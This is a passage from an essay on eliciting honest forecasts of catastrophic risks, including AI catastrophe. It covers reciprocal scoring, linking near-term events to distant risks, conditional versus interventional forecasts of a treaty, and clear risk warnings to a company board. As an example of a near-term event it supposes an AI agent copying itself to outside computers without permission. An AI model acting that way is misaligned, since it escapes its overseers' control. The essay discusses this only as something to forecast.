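which is lowest when q is zero, whatever she believes. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes the same incentive for an employee who has to estimate the chance that her firm goes bankrupt and will be paid afterwards only if it doesn't.

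Checking only some of the forecasts doesn't cause this problem. A journal could ask experts how likely each of ten studies is to replicate, then repeat one study chosen at random and pay the experts according to how accurate their forecasts for it were. They would still do best by reporting what they believe, because the chance that a forecast is checked doesn't depend on the result. With extinction it does, because nobody would be left to check the forecast if extinction happened.

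Reciprocal scoring avoids the problem by rewarding forecasters before anyone knows the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two teams and reward each forecaster for coming close to the other team's median forecast. If a forecaster expects the other team to consider the question carefully, her best guess at their median should be close to her best guess at the truth.

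In a test of the incentive, 1,284 people recruited online made forecasts in ten tasks. One group could earn money for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, a second could earn it for predicting the forecasts of a group of superforecasters, and a third had no reward for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. Lehmann notes that this differs from the proposed method, because the participants were predicting known experts instead of people like themselves. He also cites a 2025 study of low-probability events, in which scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts improved accuracy as much as the Brier score did. But after reviewing more than 25 methods for eliciting beliefs that nobody can check, he calls the evidence "sparse and weak" and doesn't yet recommend using them in policy.

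Reciprocal scoring can't remove caution that everyone shares. If every forecaster believes 2% but expects the others to say 6%, they will all say 6% and collect the full prize. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with good records have no reason to expect each other to be biased. That is plausible for elections and economic growth, but a good record on those questions is weaker evidence of how people answer questions about extinction.

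Forecasters might also coordinate on an answer that takes no effort. If three people win a prize for agreeing on how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, they can win by all answering zero as well as by estimating carefully. Proposed remedies include choosing forecasters who value their reputation for careful work, requiring them to contribute visibly to team discussions, and having outside judges rate their reasoning. A forecaster might also ignore information she thinks the other team lacks, so Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, in which useful information is more likely to reach both sides. None of these remedies helps with a forecaster who cares more about the policy than about the prize. Lehmann sets such people aside as a separate problem, but they are common in debates about AI.

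### Events that can be scored sooner

Like advocates, forecasters can build a track record by predicting events over the next year or so, such as security breaches or new regulations. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones.

Linking these near events to a distant catastrophe makes them more useful. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that an AI agent will copy itself to outside computers without permission next year. She says her credence in an AI catastrophe by 2050 will be 10% if that happens and 1.25% if it doesn't. Her credence today should then be

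0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1.25% = 3%.

If she has reported 15%, at least one of her numbers is wrong, and anyone can ask her now to explain the difference. A year later, they can check whether she revised her estimate as she said she would. These checks test whether she is consistent, but the 10% could still be far too high or too low.

### What would the precaution change?

A decision-maker also needs to know how much a precaution would lower the risk. Karger and colleagues warn against estimating this by comparing two conditional forecasts, such as the chance of catastrophe if governments sign a treaty on AI and the chance if they don't. They give the example of mask mandates. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster may expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if she is sure that masks save lives.

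The next table applies their warning to the treaty. The numbers are invented, and governments sign either this year or not at all.

| | AI is very dangerous | AI is fairly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is the case | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that governments sign | 70% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe without the treaty | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe with the treaty | 10% | 0.5% |

The treaty halves the risk in both cases. But a forecaster who answers the two questions correctly will give a 6.5% chance of catastrophe if governments sign and 2.5% if they don't, because governments are more likely to sign if AI is very dangerous. A careless reader would conclude that the treaty more than doubles the risk.

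The solution is to ask for two forecasts, one assuming that governments adopt the treaty immediately, with everything else as it is today, and one assuming that they are certain not to adopt it. The forecaster gives 2.4% for the first and 4.8% for the second. The forecaster's overall estimate is 3.4%, because it allows for the chance that governments sign anyway. Comparing the 2.4% with this overall estimate, instead of with the 4.8%, would understate the treaty's effect.

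Karger and colleagues had superforecasters rank 13 possible US policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths, using reciprocal scoring and questions about immediate adoption. They report that the recommendations stood up well in hindsight. This is weaker support than a score against known outcomes, because nobody can observe how many people would have died under the policies the government didn't adopt.

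### One warning, written twice

Suppose a company's safety team has a credence of 2% that a new model will lead to a major cyberattack, and regards an underestimate as ten times as bad as an overestimate. If the team adjusts its odds accordingly, it will write:

> There is a 17% chance that this model will lead to a catastrophic cyberattack. It is not safe to release.

The board can't tell what counts as catastrophic, when the attack might happen or whether the 17% already includes a margin for safety. If it adds its own margin, it will count the same harm twice. With the same evidence and the same concern about the harm, the team could write:

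> We put the chance at 2% that attackers using this model will cause at least $10 billion of damage by the end of 2028. This assumes that the company releases it in January with its present safeguards and that nobody takes further precautions. Our forecasters' individual estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, and we have not raised the average to be safe. If such an attack happens, we expect the damage to average $30 billion, including deaths and injuries at the values that government agencies use. Three more months of testing would cost $100 million and prevent about a third of that damage. The delay is therefore worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 1%, a threshold that the board approved before it saw our forecast. Although an attack is unlikely, we recommend the delay because our 2% estimate is above that threshold. If the tests bring our estimate below 1% and the costs stay the same,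 we will recommend release.
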